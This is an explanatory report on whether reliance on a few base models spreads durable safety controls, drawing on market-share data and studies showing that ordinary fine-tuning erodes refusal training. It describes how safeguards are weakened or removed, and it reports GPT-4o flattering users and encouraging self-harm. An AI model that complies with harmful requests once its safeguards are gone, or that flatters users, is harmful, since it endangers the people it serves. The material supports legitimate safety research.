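# Whether concentration in base models makes built-in safety controls more common and durable

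## The claim and the terms it depends on

Most companies that sell an AI product build it on a base model, a pre-trained model that others can adapt, instead of training their own, and they choose from a fairly short list. One view is that this is good for safety, because a company that trains its base model to refuse requests for help with a weapon only has to do so once for every product built on that model to benefit. The opposing worry is that a single mistake by the same company could also affect all of those products.

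### From base model to product

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides AI development into stages, and different companies sometimes carry out different stages. In pre-training, a developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units affect one another. The process takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, and a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Pre-training produces a base model, which has not yet had safety training.

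The developer then fine-tunes the base model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The developer also rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, usually happens at this stage and turns the base model into a safety-trained model. A provider is a company that makes a base model and offers it to others. It can keep the weights on servers that it or its partners control (a hosted model), or let anyone download, run and change them (an open-weight model).

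Other firms then adapt the model. The lightest way to do this is with a prompt, written instructions that come before the user's message and leave the weights unchanged. Fine-tuning for a trade such as legal drafting changes the weights. So does compression, which stores each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company compressed most of the weights of its larger open-weight model to 4.25 bits each, which lets the model run on a single graphics chip despite having 117 billion weights.

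A derivative model is a model made from another model's weights by fine-tuning, compression or merging (combining the weights of several models). A downstream product is an application that runs on a base model or a derivative model, whoever made it. Several steps can separate a base model's provider from a downstream product. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes a growing layer of intermediaries that mainly compress, fine-tune and repackage other people's base models.

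The safety controls a firm inherits depend heavily on which version of a model it starts from. Some providers publish both a safety-trained model and the raw base model, which has had no refusal training, so a firm that builds on the raw version inherits none.

A raw base model can still have some safety tendencies. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports tests on small models of an earlier generation, including Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, in which the raw versions refused 48% of harmful requests and the chat versions 90%. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that pre-training data affects how well or badly a model behaves, and that later training reduces the effect without removing it. Developers can also use pre-training deliberately to make a model safer. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes raw base models whose pre-training included regular reflections on safety. On one test, their harmful compliance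 rate (the share of harmful requests a model fulfils, which papers often call the attack success rate) fell from 9.9% to 2.9%, and to 1.0% in a variant of the method. Still, a product maker can't rely on a model that refuses only about half of harmful requests, and does so by accident of its training text.

### Where a control can sit

A built-in control is part of the model's weights. Refusal training is a familiar example. Another is pre-training data filtering, where the developer removes dangerous material from the data the model first learns from, so that the model lacks the knowledge rather than declining to share it. OpenAI used both for gpt-oss, filtering out hazardous biological material in particular.

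Built-in controls go wherever the weights go, so the optimistic view relies on them. But anyone who can change the weights can also weaken the controls. For an open-weight model, that includes everybody with a copy and enough computing power. For a hosted model, it includes the provider and any customers it sells fine-tuning to. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, think that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make this laborious. They do see differences among built-in controls. Filtering training data seems to last better when it removes a whole scientific field than when it targets a general tendency such as toxicity.

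Provider-side controls run on the provider's machines, outside the model's weights. They include input and output filters, monitoring for misuse, and the power to suspend accounts. Users of a hosted model may find ways around a filter, but only the provider can switch it off. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a provider that hosts its model can update filters, revoke access, monitor use, or shut the model down. A provider that publishes the weights gives up most of these powers.

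Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that it flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. A provider can publish a filter along with the weights, but a user who has both can easily disable the filter. OpenAI warns in its model card that some firms will have to add their own safeguards to match the protections around its hosted models. So even when many firms build on the same open-weight model, each one makes its own decision about provider-side controls.

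Licences and usage terms are the third place, and the weakest, because anyone can ignore them in practice even though only the provider can legally waive them. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Only 21.2% referred to an acceptable use policy, while 61.4% carried permissive open-source licences, which grant broad rights to use and modify the model and leave little legal room for restrictions. A policy may not bind users who never actively accepted it, since American courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. Providers that cannot see what people do with downloaded weights will also rarely know whom to sue. OpenAI released gpt-oss with a usage policy but under the permissive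 Apache 2.0 licence, so on this reading the policy's legal force is doubtful.

Licence terms are also lost as models pass from one developer to another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models on Hugging Face, found that derivative models tended to move to looser licences, even from Google's Gemma licence, which requires people to pass on its terms. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) traced licences from models into application code and found that applications kept licences written specifically for machine-learning models in 0.4% of cases. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for military purposes, which Meta's terms forbade, as a sign that such terms give little practical security.

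### Measuring concentration

Concentration is the degree to which a few base models or providers account for most use. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is the sum of squared market shares, so large shares count for much more than small ones. Economists often state it on a scale up to 10,000, but Longpre and colleagues rescale it to run from near 0 (many small firms) to 1 (monopoly). On that scale, *n* equal competitors give an index of 1/*n*.

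Measured concentration depends heavily on what one counts as a competitor. Suppose that 100 companies each make one derivative model, and that each model has 1% of total use. The HHI is 100 × 0.01² = 0.01, which is about as dispersed as real markets get. Suppose also that 60 of these models descend from base model A and 40 from base model B. Counting the same market by base model gives an HHI of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, slightly more concentrated than an even split between two firms.

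Longpre and colleagues face this choice in their data, where each download of a derivative model can be credited to its maker or to the maker of the original base model. They regard both methods as valid, and both are useful here. Counting by original maker reflects how few providers could install a control that reaches most use, while counting by derivative maker reflects how many firms could then damage that control.

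Neither figure shows whether anyone installed a control. Prevalence is the share of products, or of use, in which a control is present. Durability is how much modification a control withstands before it stops working. Suppose A's provider gave it refusal training, while B's provider published only a raw base model and nobody downstream adds refusals to it. If every maker leaves A's refusals intact, their prevalence is 60%. If half of A's descendants lose them during fine-tuning, prevalence drops to 30%. If instead B is the safety-trained model and A is the raw one, prevalence cannot exceed 40%. The HHI by origin is 0.52 in every case.

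### How the claim arose

In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "foundation models", the other common name for base models. They used "homogenization" to describe the convergence of many applications on a few models. They thought an improvement to one of these models could benefit the whole field of language processing at once, but that the model's defects "are inherited by all the adapted models downstream".

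Moving from improvements in general to safety controls requires a further step, and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) gave a reason to doubt that step. A base model's flaws spread downstream and remain until somebody repairs them, but a developer's safeguards may need maintenance. They may stop working once other people fine-tune, alter or combine the developer's models, and those people may never adopt a later fix.

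The AI researcher Matthew Barnett stated the optimistic view in 2023, almost in passing, while revisiting a 2019 report in which Eric Drexler described advanced AI as a large collection of specialised services. Barnett thought the report had missed the economics of base models. If automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, but a general model costs $999 billion and each further task then costs only $1 billion, nobody will start from scratch twice, and few firms will be able to afford the general model. Barnett saw that problems in the base model might therefore carry over into products throughout the economy. But development would also be centralised and thus controllable, which was "perhaps a safety bonus" that loosely cancelled out the danger. Barnett hedged this claim heavily and did not try to measure either the danger or the bonus.

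One reader replied with a rule from distributed systems, in which many machines share the work. Individual parts will fail, so engineers add spares and try to keep the failures from coinciding. The reader expected AI systems to fail in their aims as inevitably as software has bugs, and argued that a drift towards monopoly in base models makes it likelier that all the systems, spares included, will fail together. If AI controlled a military, for example, one bug could set off a coup. Several systems with unrelated faults could prevent it, but only if the market offers several. The reader wanted strong competition among proprietary and open models, with government support if necessary.

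Barnett and the reader could both be right. Barnett was writing about how easily someone can control a centralised industry, and the reader about what happens when that control fails. A concentrated market might have fewer failures, each of which reaches further. The reply also takes for granted that separately made models fail separately, which is not obvious. Bommasani and colleagues had already observed that models trained on similar data tend to pick up similar errors, so a second or third provider may add less independence than the count suggests. (Whether developers with fewer rivals take more care is a different argument, which Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek have examined.)

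### What would have to be true

The claim combines three conclusions: concentration makes controls more common, makes them harder to remove, and lowers total harm. Evidence for one does not establish the others. A control could be present in nine out of ten products and still be easy to remove from all of them. Each conclusion also needs a comparison with a less concentrated market. If a dozen smaller providers would all have used the same refusal training, concentration did not cause its adoption.

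For the full claim to hold, five premises have to be true.

1. A few base models account for most use. Market measurements bear on this: spending, traffic, downloads, and family trees that trace derivative models to their origin.

2. The leading models carry controls that work. Here the evidence comes from safety audits, and it is not enough to see that a model refuses a lot. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it fulfilled harmful ones. Llama-3-8B refused 11% of the harmless requests and fulfilled 0.3% of the harmful ones. Another model, Airavata, refused 41% of the harmless requests and still fulfilled 12% of the harmful ones.

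3. The controls pass into products. Researchers can test this by comparing models before and after ordinary fine-tuning, and by surveying the derivative models that people actually share. The route matters too. A firm that only writes a prompt for a hosted model gets the built-in controls and the provider's filters, whereas a firm that downloads the weights gets the built-in controls alone.

4. The controls survive modification, including by people who want them gone. Tampering experiments show how much effort removal takes. Models in circulation show how often people bother, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that someone fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. How much use those models get is a separate matter.

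5. Concentration does not add harms that outweigh the gain. The main candidate is shared failure, a fault that appears at the same time in many products because they have a common source. Tests of whether products on the same model make the same mistakes bear on this, as do records of real incidents. Economic models bear on it as well, because a provider's market position affects how much it will spend on preventing such faults.

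## How concentrated the use of base models is

In *Downstream AI products benefit (and suffer) from access to upstream AI*, Cen, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) expected products built on base models to multiply, but could not tell whether the base models would come from many competing firms or from one or two. The number of language-model developers has since grown, from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*. That count doesn't show how use is divided among them, and the OECD acknowledges that data on market shares are hard to obtain. There is one long and fairly complete record for open-weight models, but the data for hosted models are patchy, and each figure counts something different.

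### Downloads of open-weight models

Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, used the site's internal logs of weekly downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped any model with fewer than 200 downloads in total. That left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads, 97.6% of the total. Paid annotators also identified by hand what each of 2,875 models did and which model it came from. These were the models that made the top 200 in any week, and they accounted for about half of all downloads.

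Old models are still downloaded for reasons that have little to do with use. For example, the software tests for vLLM, a popular program for running language models, automatically download a small Meta model from 2022. To exclude these downloads, Longpre and colleagues count a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. They argue that a better version usually replaces a model well within a year. However, the filter also excludes real use of older models by firms that saw no reason to switch.

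In one count, Longpre and colleagues credit downloads of derivative models to the original makers, which is the more useful measure for the first premise. By this count, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40% and 60% of downloads before late 2022. After Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, came out, thousands of people adapted it to their own styles, and the share of downloads held by developers outside the top 20 grew from 20% to more than half. By 2025 the three American companies had only a marginal share.

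The HHI, the sum of squared market shares, moved in the same direction. It was highest in 2021, fell most steeply in early 2024, and rose again in 2025 as two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, gained share. For 2021, Longpre and colleagues give values of around 0.3 for countries and 0.6 for developers, but they probably swapped the two. The developer index could not have exceeded 0.6² = 0.36, because the three leading developers together had at most 60% of downloads.

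The figures for the latest year, August 2024 to August 2025, are grouped by who published the file. The largest publisher, with 16.4%, was lmstudio-community, which trains no base models but compresses other people's models to run on home computers. Two similar groups, comfy and mlx-community, had another 8% between them. DeepSeek had 9.6% and Qwen 4.6%. The ten largest shares imply an HHI of roughly 0.05, about the same as twenty publishers with equal shares would have.

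That figure badly understates concentration among the original makers, because the 24% of downloads that went to the three repackagers were of models made by other developers. If all of those models came from DeepSeek and Qwen, those two developers would have 39% of downloads instead of 14%. Their actual share is somewhere in between, before counting the many smaller publishers who also adapt other developers' models. Meta is not among the ten largest publishers, yet a repackaged version of its small Llama 3.2 model was one of the ten most-downloaded models.

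Most of these downloads are not of chatbots, which is a more basic problem for the safety argument. In 2025 text generators made up about 20% of downloads. Image generators made up 23%, as did models that label text or turn it into numbers for a search engine. Developers don't give text classifiers refusal training, because a classifier can't comply with a harmful request. The high concentration in 2021 was mostly in models of this sort, such as Google's BERT, so the decline since then does not mean that refusals were once easy to spread and no longer are.

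Downloads are also a loose measure of use. A copy that is never run and a copy that serves a million customers from a company's own servers each count as one download. The data leave out models that their makers had deleted by the time of the study. Longpre and colleagues recommend using the figures for broad trends and relative popularity, and advise against reading them as precise measures of concentration.

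### Family trees

Another way to measure concentration is to count a model's descendants instead of its downloads. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* traced recorded parentage across the 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. The family tree that starts from IBM's Granite 3.1 contains 147 models over five generations. Eighteen of them derive directly from Granite 3.1, and only two of those have descendants of their own. Many trees have this shape, with one popular parent whose children mostly have no descendants, although a few trees run to nearly 40 generations.

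The study's counts allow a rough calculation of concentration. It found 191,072 links between a parent and a fine-tuned child, and 119.8 million pairs of siblings, meaning models fine-tuned from the same parent. That many children could form about 18.3 billion pairs, so two fine-tuned models picked at random have the same parent with a probability of

119.8 million ÷ 18.3 billion ≈ 0.0066

This is also approximately the HHI of parents, since the index equals the chance that two random picks belong to the same firm. It corresponds to about 150 equally popular parents, which is few for a site with 1.86 million models but far more than a handful.

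The true figure for makers must be higher. Each size of a model line counts as a separate family in the trees, so two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 are treated as unrelated. The calculation also goes back only one generation and leaves out any parent that the uploader did not record. In the other direction, it gives a model that nobody uses the same weight as one with a million users.

*Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) uses the same data to study models that take both images and text. In biology, a founder effect occurs when a few individuals start a new population and their traits become common in it. Cebrian found something similar. Developers almost never turned a text-only model into an image-text model by fine-tuning (50 cases out of 22,928), and 94.5% of the image-text models made by fine-tuning started from an existing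 image-text model. Donut, an early document-reading model from the Korean company Naver, is the parent in 28.2% of the links between image-text models, and the top three parents account for 48.9%. (The shares of the fifteen parents listed add up to 100%, which suggests that Cebrian left all other parents out of the total and that the real shares are lower.) The dominance of the earliest founders later faded as developers used a wider range of parents.

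For the same fifteen parents, the HHI is 0.13 when each model is counted separately and 0.22 when models are grouped by original maker. The HHI is higher by maker because some makers have several models among the fifteen. Four are Qwen models, which together have 29%, slightly more than Donut. Six are Google models, including one that another group repackaged, and together they have 19%.

About 60% of image-text models have no recorded parent, but not all of them are independent work. Cebrian points out that many image-text models contain an existing text model. The name of the second most popular parent in the list, llava-v1.6-mistral-7b, includes the name of a text model from the French company Mistral.

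### Hosted models

The best academic data on hosted models come from a study of the stock market, *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026). The study uses records from OpenRouter, a company that passes customers' requests on to more than 400 models from competing makers. The records cover 380 trillion tokens, the word fragments the industry uses to measure and price text, from January 2024 to April 2026. Some of the models are open-weight models that a company runs as a paid service.

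| HHI on OpenRouter | First week of 2024 | Mid-April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By maker, requests | 0.176 | 0.157 |
| By maker, tokens | 0.151 | 0.112 |
| By maker, dollars | 0.200 | 0.344 |
| By model, tokens | 0.106 | 0.033 |
| By model, dollars | 0.098 | 0.096 |

The market has become less concentrated when measured in tokens, and is now about as concentrated as one with nine equal makers, but it has become much more concentrated when measured in dollars, where the equivalent is three. The trends differ because prices vary so much. Open-weight models handle 48% of the tokens but earn 15% of the money, so a token from a closed model costs about five times as much on average. Tokens and requests are probably the better guide to how common a safety control is, since a cheap model can answer a harmful question as readily as an expensive one. Dollars matter more for who can afford to build the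 control.

Use is less concentrated by model than by maker. *State of AI* (2026), an earlier study of OpenRouter traffic, found that no single model dominates, and the very low index by model supports this. The leading models also change quickly. Borri and colleagues found that after twelve weeks only 35% of the top ten models by tokens were still in the top ten, compared with 85% of the top ten makers. In practice, a leading provider has to install a control again in each new model, several times a year, and get it right each time, rather than install it once as the optimistic view assumes.

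OpenRouter's customers are not typical, however. Longpre and colleagues decided against using its figures because its users and its selection of models are both limited. Borri and colleagues think it over-represents developers and sophisticated users, and estimate that it carries about 2% of the world's tokens. The other 98% may look quite different. Google alone reported processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in 2026, which would be 46% to 64% of the world total, based on Borri and colleagues' rough estimate of 5 to 7 quadrillion.

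Figures for consumer products suggest heavy concentration. In a July 2026 opinion on AI agents, its term for assistants that can plan and act as well as chat, France's competition authority put the combined world share of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at over 84% in May 2026, according to the trade site PPC Land. The figure comes from Sensor Tower, which tracks app use, and it is not clear whether it counts users, visits or something else. Nation Thailand's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026) cites a clearer figure from the same firm: ChatGPT had 46.4% of the monthly users of AI assistants at the end of that month. But these are mostly the providers' own products, so the figures show how many people a provider can reach directly and are only weak evidence of how many other companies build on its models.

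*The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that Anthropic received 40% of large companies' spending on language models in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. In 2023, OpenAI had 50%, Anthropic 12% and Google 7%. The leader changed, but the HHI calculated from these three shares alone was similar in both years, at 0.27 in 2023 and 0.28 in 2025. These survey figures are second-hand and appear to come from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, so the ranking deserves some suspicion.

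Another survey reverses this ranking. In *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, Marshall (2026) reports that of 162 companies that named a main platform for building agents in August 2026, 33% named OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic. Both surveys could be right, since a company can spend most of its money with one provider and build its agents on another's platform. But which provider's controls appear to reach the most business users depends on which survey is used.

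### Customers with several providers

Many customers use more than one provider. On OpenRouter, 70% of accounts have used at least two, and the average account has used more than five models. The share among all customers is probably lower, because a service that offers a choice of models attracts people who want to use several.

Use is much more concentrated within individual applications. Borri and colleagues found that only 36% of applications used two or more models in the latest month, and that the typical application sent all of its tokens to one. Companies also seem reluctant to switch providers. According to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*, 11% of enterprise teams changed provider in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used.

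A company may hold contracts with three providers and still run each of its products on a single model. This makes it easier for controls to become common, because the safety of each product then depends mainly on one provider's work. But few products then have a second model ready to take over if the first develops a fault.

### Makers, hosts and countries

An open-weight model can have one maker and dozens of hosts. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) measured this with data from AI Ping, their company's service for sending requests to open-weight models on many hosts. In the last quarter of 2025, five of the sixteen models they list received 87.4% of the requests, and the HHI by model was 0.20. The two most popular models, both from DeepSeek, received 57.3% of the requests, so the HHI by maker would be at least 0.33. Yet 24 of the 29 hosts in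 the sample offered a DeepSeek model. Li and colleagues warn against treating these shares of one company's traffic as global.

All 24 hosts get DeepSeek's refusal training unless they change the weights, but each chooses its own filters. Li and colleagues list safety layers and compression among the differences between hosts. So the same traffic is highly concentrated when measured by built-in controls, even though it is spread widely across hosts that add their own.

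Large cloud companies could reduce that dispersion. They run marketplaces where they rent out other firms' models, and a filter on a whole marketplace would cover many makers. Three cloud companies had 74% of the world cloud market in 2023, according to the OECD, although that figure covers all cloud computing and not just AI. The French authority wants competition regulators to watch these marketplaces.

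The OECD finds that the overwhelming majority of leading models come from the United States or China, so those two governments could in principle set rules for nearly all of them. But models published by American and Chinese organisations made up only 33% of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face. Individuals and international online groups such as lmstudio-community published the models behind most of the rest. A rule that either government applied to publishers would miss those groups, even when the base model was American or Chinese.

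### Distillation

All of these family trees trace models through their weights. Longpre and colleagues count a model as derived only if it starts from another model's weights. This excludes distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The student can come to answer much like the teacher without containing any of the teacher's weights.

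In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 along with six smaller models, which it made by distillation, training existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers. Their weights descend from Alibaba's and Meta's models, so a count that credits the original maker assigns their downloads to Alibaba and Meta, even though they learned to reason from R1's answers. If a developer instead trains a new model from scratch on another model's answers, the records show no link between the two. An open-weight model can also be distilled from a hosted one, since anyone who can query a hosted model can collect its answers. Providers often forbid this in their terms, which gives developers a reason not to disclose it.

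There are therefore fewer independent sources of behaviour than appear from the records, by an unknown margin. But these hidden links between models do little to spread safety controls. A student model learns its teacher's refusals only if its training examples include some of them. It gains nothing from the filtering of the teacher's pre-training data, because its own pre-training may have included the material that the teacher's maker left out.

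### Whether a few base models account for most use

The first premise is probably true for hosted models, as long as "a few base models" means the models of a few makers. The spending and consumer figures both support this, though they differ on who is ahead. OpenRouter's token counts are the best evidence against it, but they cover a small and unusual part of the market. The leaders could still change. The OECD calls the market highly oligopolistic but also finds that models stay at the frontier of quality and price for only a few months.

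The evidence is weaker for open-weight models. Their use is clearly more concentrated by original maker than by publisher, and concentration was increasing in 2025, but nobody has published a concentration index for text generators alone. DeepSeek and Qwen may account for most of the use that matters, or for well under half.

This slightly weakens the case that concentration makes built-in safety controls more common and durable. Concentration is clearest among hosted models, which depend least on controls inside the weights because their providers can also run filters and suspend accounts. Open-weight models depend most on built-in controls, but many other people can modify the models that the few large developers release.

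## What ordinary fine-tuning does to safety training

Most firms that fine-tune a model want it to do something like sort customer complaints or write in the house style, so they train it on examples of that without thinking about its refusals. If refusal training doesn't survive this, a provider's safety work can disappear from a product without anyone deciding to remove it.

### The 2023 finding

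Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. They fine-tuned two safety-trained models, OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat, on public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 graded the answers. Training on one of the collections raised the share of answers with the worst grade from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2.

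Both models are now out of date, but later work has mostly confirmed the effect. Its size varies greatly, partly because researchers measure it in different ways.

### Recent measurements

In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five small open-weight models on four tasks: sorting news by topic, judging whether a film review is positive, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. The harmful compliance rate, averaged over the twenty model-task combinations, rose from 32.21% to 39.91%. A reusable safety add-on then lowered it to 28.44%.

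| Model | Before fine-tuning | After (mean of four tasks) | Smallest and largest change, in points | With add-on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7% | 42.9% | +4.5, +17.6 | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 51.0% | +5.0, +19.1 | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.6% | 41.9% | +6.5, +24.7 | 32.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | 23.1% | 23.7% | −2.9, +4.3 | 11.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 40.2% | −2.6, +8.1 | 35.8% |

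The rate rose in 17 of the 20 combinations and fell slightly in the other three. On average, fine-tuning on film reviews raised it most and fine-tuning on yes-or-no questions raised it least, though the order differed between models. The paper counts five model families, but three of the five models are Alibaba's, so the average is weighted towards that company's models.

The starting rates look very high for safety-trained models, probably because of the grader. Wang and colleagues used an automatic grader for the main results and checked Qwen2.5-7B with a second one. The second grader flagged 56 of 2,400 answers (2.3%) before fine-tuning and 80 (3.3%) after. Both graders' results show that fine-tuning made the model less safe, but the first grader's rates of harmful answers are more than ten times the second's.

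Graders can also mark a meaningless answer as harmful. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models and, as a firm would, kept whichever version did best at the task. Four of the tasks had checkable answers, which gives 16 combinations of model and task. The share of harmful answers fell in five combinations, rose by less than three percentage points in eight, and rose by about eight points in one. It rose by 22 and 29 points in the other two, both after training on multiple-choice questions. Models trained this way replied with a single letter even to harmful requests, and the grader marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Wang and colleagues' tasks also call for very short answers, so part of the rise they measured may come from the same error.

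How much fine-tuning weakens safety training depends heavily on the type of data. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 138 fine-tuned versions of eight safety-trained models. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 points in 84 of them. Most of the damage came from broad collections of instructions, including coding instructions, which typically raised compliance by 15 to 22 points. Maths problems and medical exam questions mostly changed it by only a few points, although maths raised it by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B. Chance also affected the results. When the researchers repeated a run with the same model and data but different random numbers, compliance typically differed by 5 points, and once by 26. A firm therefore can't assume that its model is safe because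 another firm's similar model passed a test.

Some of the largest reported drops in safety come from training that few firms would put into a product. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on only 100 harmless examples, and harmful compliance rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. But a firm would probably notice that the model had also become less capable. Its score on a general-knowledge exam fell from 69% to 55%, and with 5,000 examples it fell to 28%, barely better than guessing.

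The same study also tested low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a gentler method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. After LoRA training on 5,000 examples, the exam score was still 65%, but harmful compliance reached 44.8%. This result is more worrying because a firm that tested only the model's general ability would have little reason to suspect a problem.

### Why refusals weaken

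One possible reason fine-tuning weakens refusal training is that refusal training changes little in the model. According to the review of earlier work in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer and depends on a small portion of the weights. Further training also tends to pull a model back towards its pre-training, which used far more data.

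Guo and colleagues measured how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the weights. The single most influential change in each block of weights, taken together, accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals, compared with 27% for answering science questions. If refusals depend on so few directions of change, an update made for some other purpose can easily disturb them. The damage from fine-tuning was also concentrated near the model's output. Copying the final layer's internal state from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 97% of the lost preference for refusing words over complying ones.

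Cao and colleagues asked whether a fine-tuned model stops distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, or still distinguishes them but refuses less. They trained a simple detector to tell the two apart from the original model's internal states, then applied it unchanged to every fine-tuned version. At the end of the user's request, the detector worked as well as before in all 138 models, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. But just before the answer began, the gap between harmful and harmless requests had typically shrunk to 38% of its original size in models with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others.

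This counts against the idea that fine-tuning simply makes a model forget what is harmful. It doesn't prove that the shrinking gap causes the lost refusals, and Cao and colleagues don't claim that it does. But it suggests that repair should take fairly little work, since the distinction is still there to build on.

### When new training data resembles the safety data

Another explanation is that new training data does more harm when it resembles the examples that taught the model to refuse. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, tested this by safety-training base models themselves, using examples from a pool of 7,774 harmful requests paired with refusals. For each later task, they picked the safety examples most similar to the task data, the least similar, or a random set. They measured similarity by comparing a model's internal representations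 of the two sets of text. Then they fine-tuned the resulting models on the task.

Llama-2-7B was trained on 5,000 safety examples and then fine-tuned to summarise conversations. Afterwards, it gave harmful answers to 39.0% of test requests if its safety data resembled the summarising task, 36.7% if the data was random, and 35.7% if it was dissimilar. The gap was wider for Llama-2-13B, whose rates were 80.3%, 76.3% and 70.0%. The study made 16 comparisons, covering four models, two harmless tasks and two amounts of safety data. Dissimilar data gave the lowest rate in all 16, averaging 6.6 points below similar data. Unexpectedly, random data gave a higher rate than similar data in five comparisons, all with general instructions as the later task. So dissimilar data seems to help, but harmful answers don't rise steadily as the safety data gets more similar to the task.

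The amount of safety data mattered more than the choice of examples. Training on the whole pool beat training on the 5,000 least similar examples in seven of eight comparisons, often by more than the choice of examples had gained. Guo and colleagues also found that resemblance explains only part of the effect. They measured resemblance to harmful examples instead of safety examples, and picked training data that pulled as little as possible in the harmful direction. Safety still collapsed in one version of Llama-3.1-8B, although this selection cut harmful compliance from 83% to 54%.

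If thousands of derivative models descend from one safety-trained model, they all inherit refusals learned from the same examples, and any set of examples will resemble some fine-tuning tasks. For example, if the provider's safety data is largely polite conversation, models fine-tuned for conversational products may all lose more of their refusals than other models, which would weaken safeguards across a whole line of business at once. This is an inference, since Hsiung and colleagues tested a handful of models, not a population of descendants.

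Hsiung and colleagues suggest that a provider keep several models trained on different safety data and choose the one whose safety data is least similar to each customer's task. A large provider can afford this, and more safety data, more easily than a small one. But there is no such choice in a market where everyone starts from one popular download. Hsiung and colleagues also advise providers to keep safety data private so that nobody can use it to design an attack, but then a firm that downloads the weights can't check how similar its task is to that data.

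### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest repair is to mix safety examples into the firm's training data. This lowered Qi and colleagues' figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo from 31.8% to about 20%, still well above the original 5.5%. Hsiung and colleagues found a larger reduction on one task, summarising conversations. When safety examples made up 3% of the data for that task, the harmful share for the Llama-2-7B model with the full safety pool fell from 29.7% to 2.7%, with no loss of summary quality. On general instructions it fell only from 32.3% to 21.7%.

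Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, compared several repairs on a version of Llama-2-7B that they had safety-trained themselves:

| Method | Maths: harmful compliance | Maths: correct | Coding: harmful compliance | Coding: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| Replaying safety examples along with the original model's outputs | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
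| Keeping internal states close to the original's | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| Penalising changes to weights important for safety | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| Merging the safety and task models afterwards | 16.0% | 22.8% | 9.3% | 14.6% |

Replay nearly eliminated harmful compliance and lowered task performance by two or three points. Penalising changes to important weights improved safety far less after fine-tuning on maths, and more than halved the coding score. Fine-tuning on maths also damaged safety much more in this study than in most of the models Cao and colleagues tested, which had presumably more thorough safety training from their own makers. This may suggest that large providers' safety training is more durable, although the two studies also differ in their models, graders and amount of fine-tuning.

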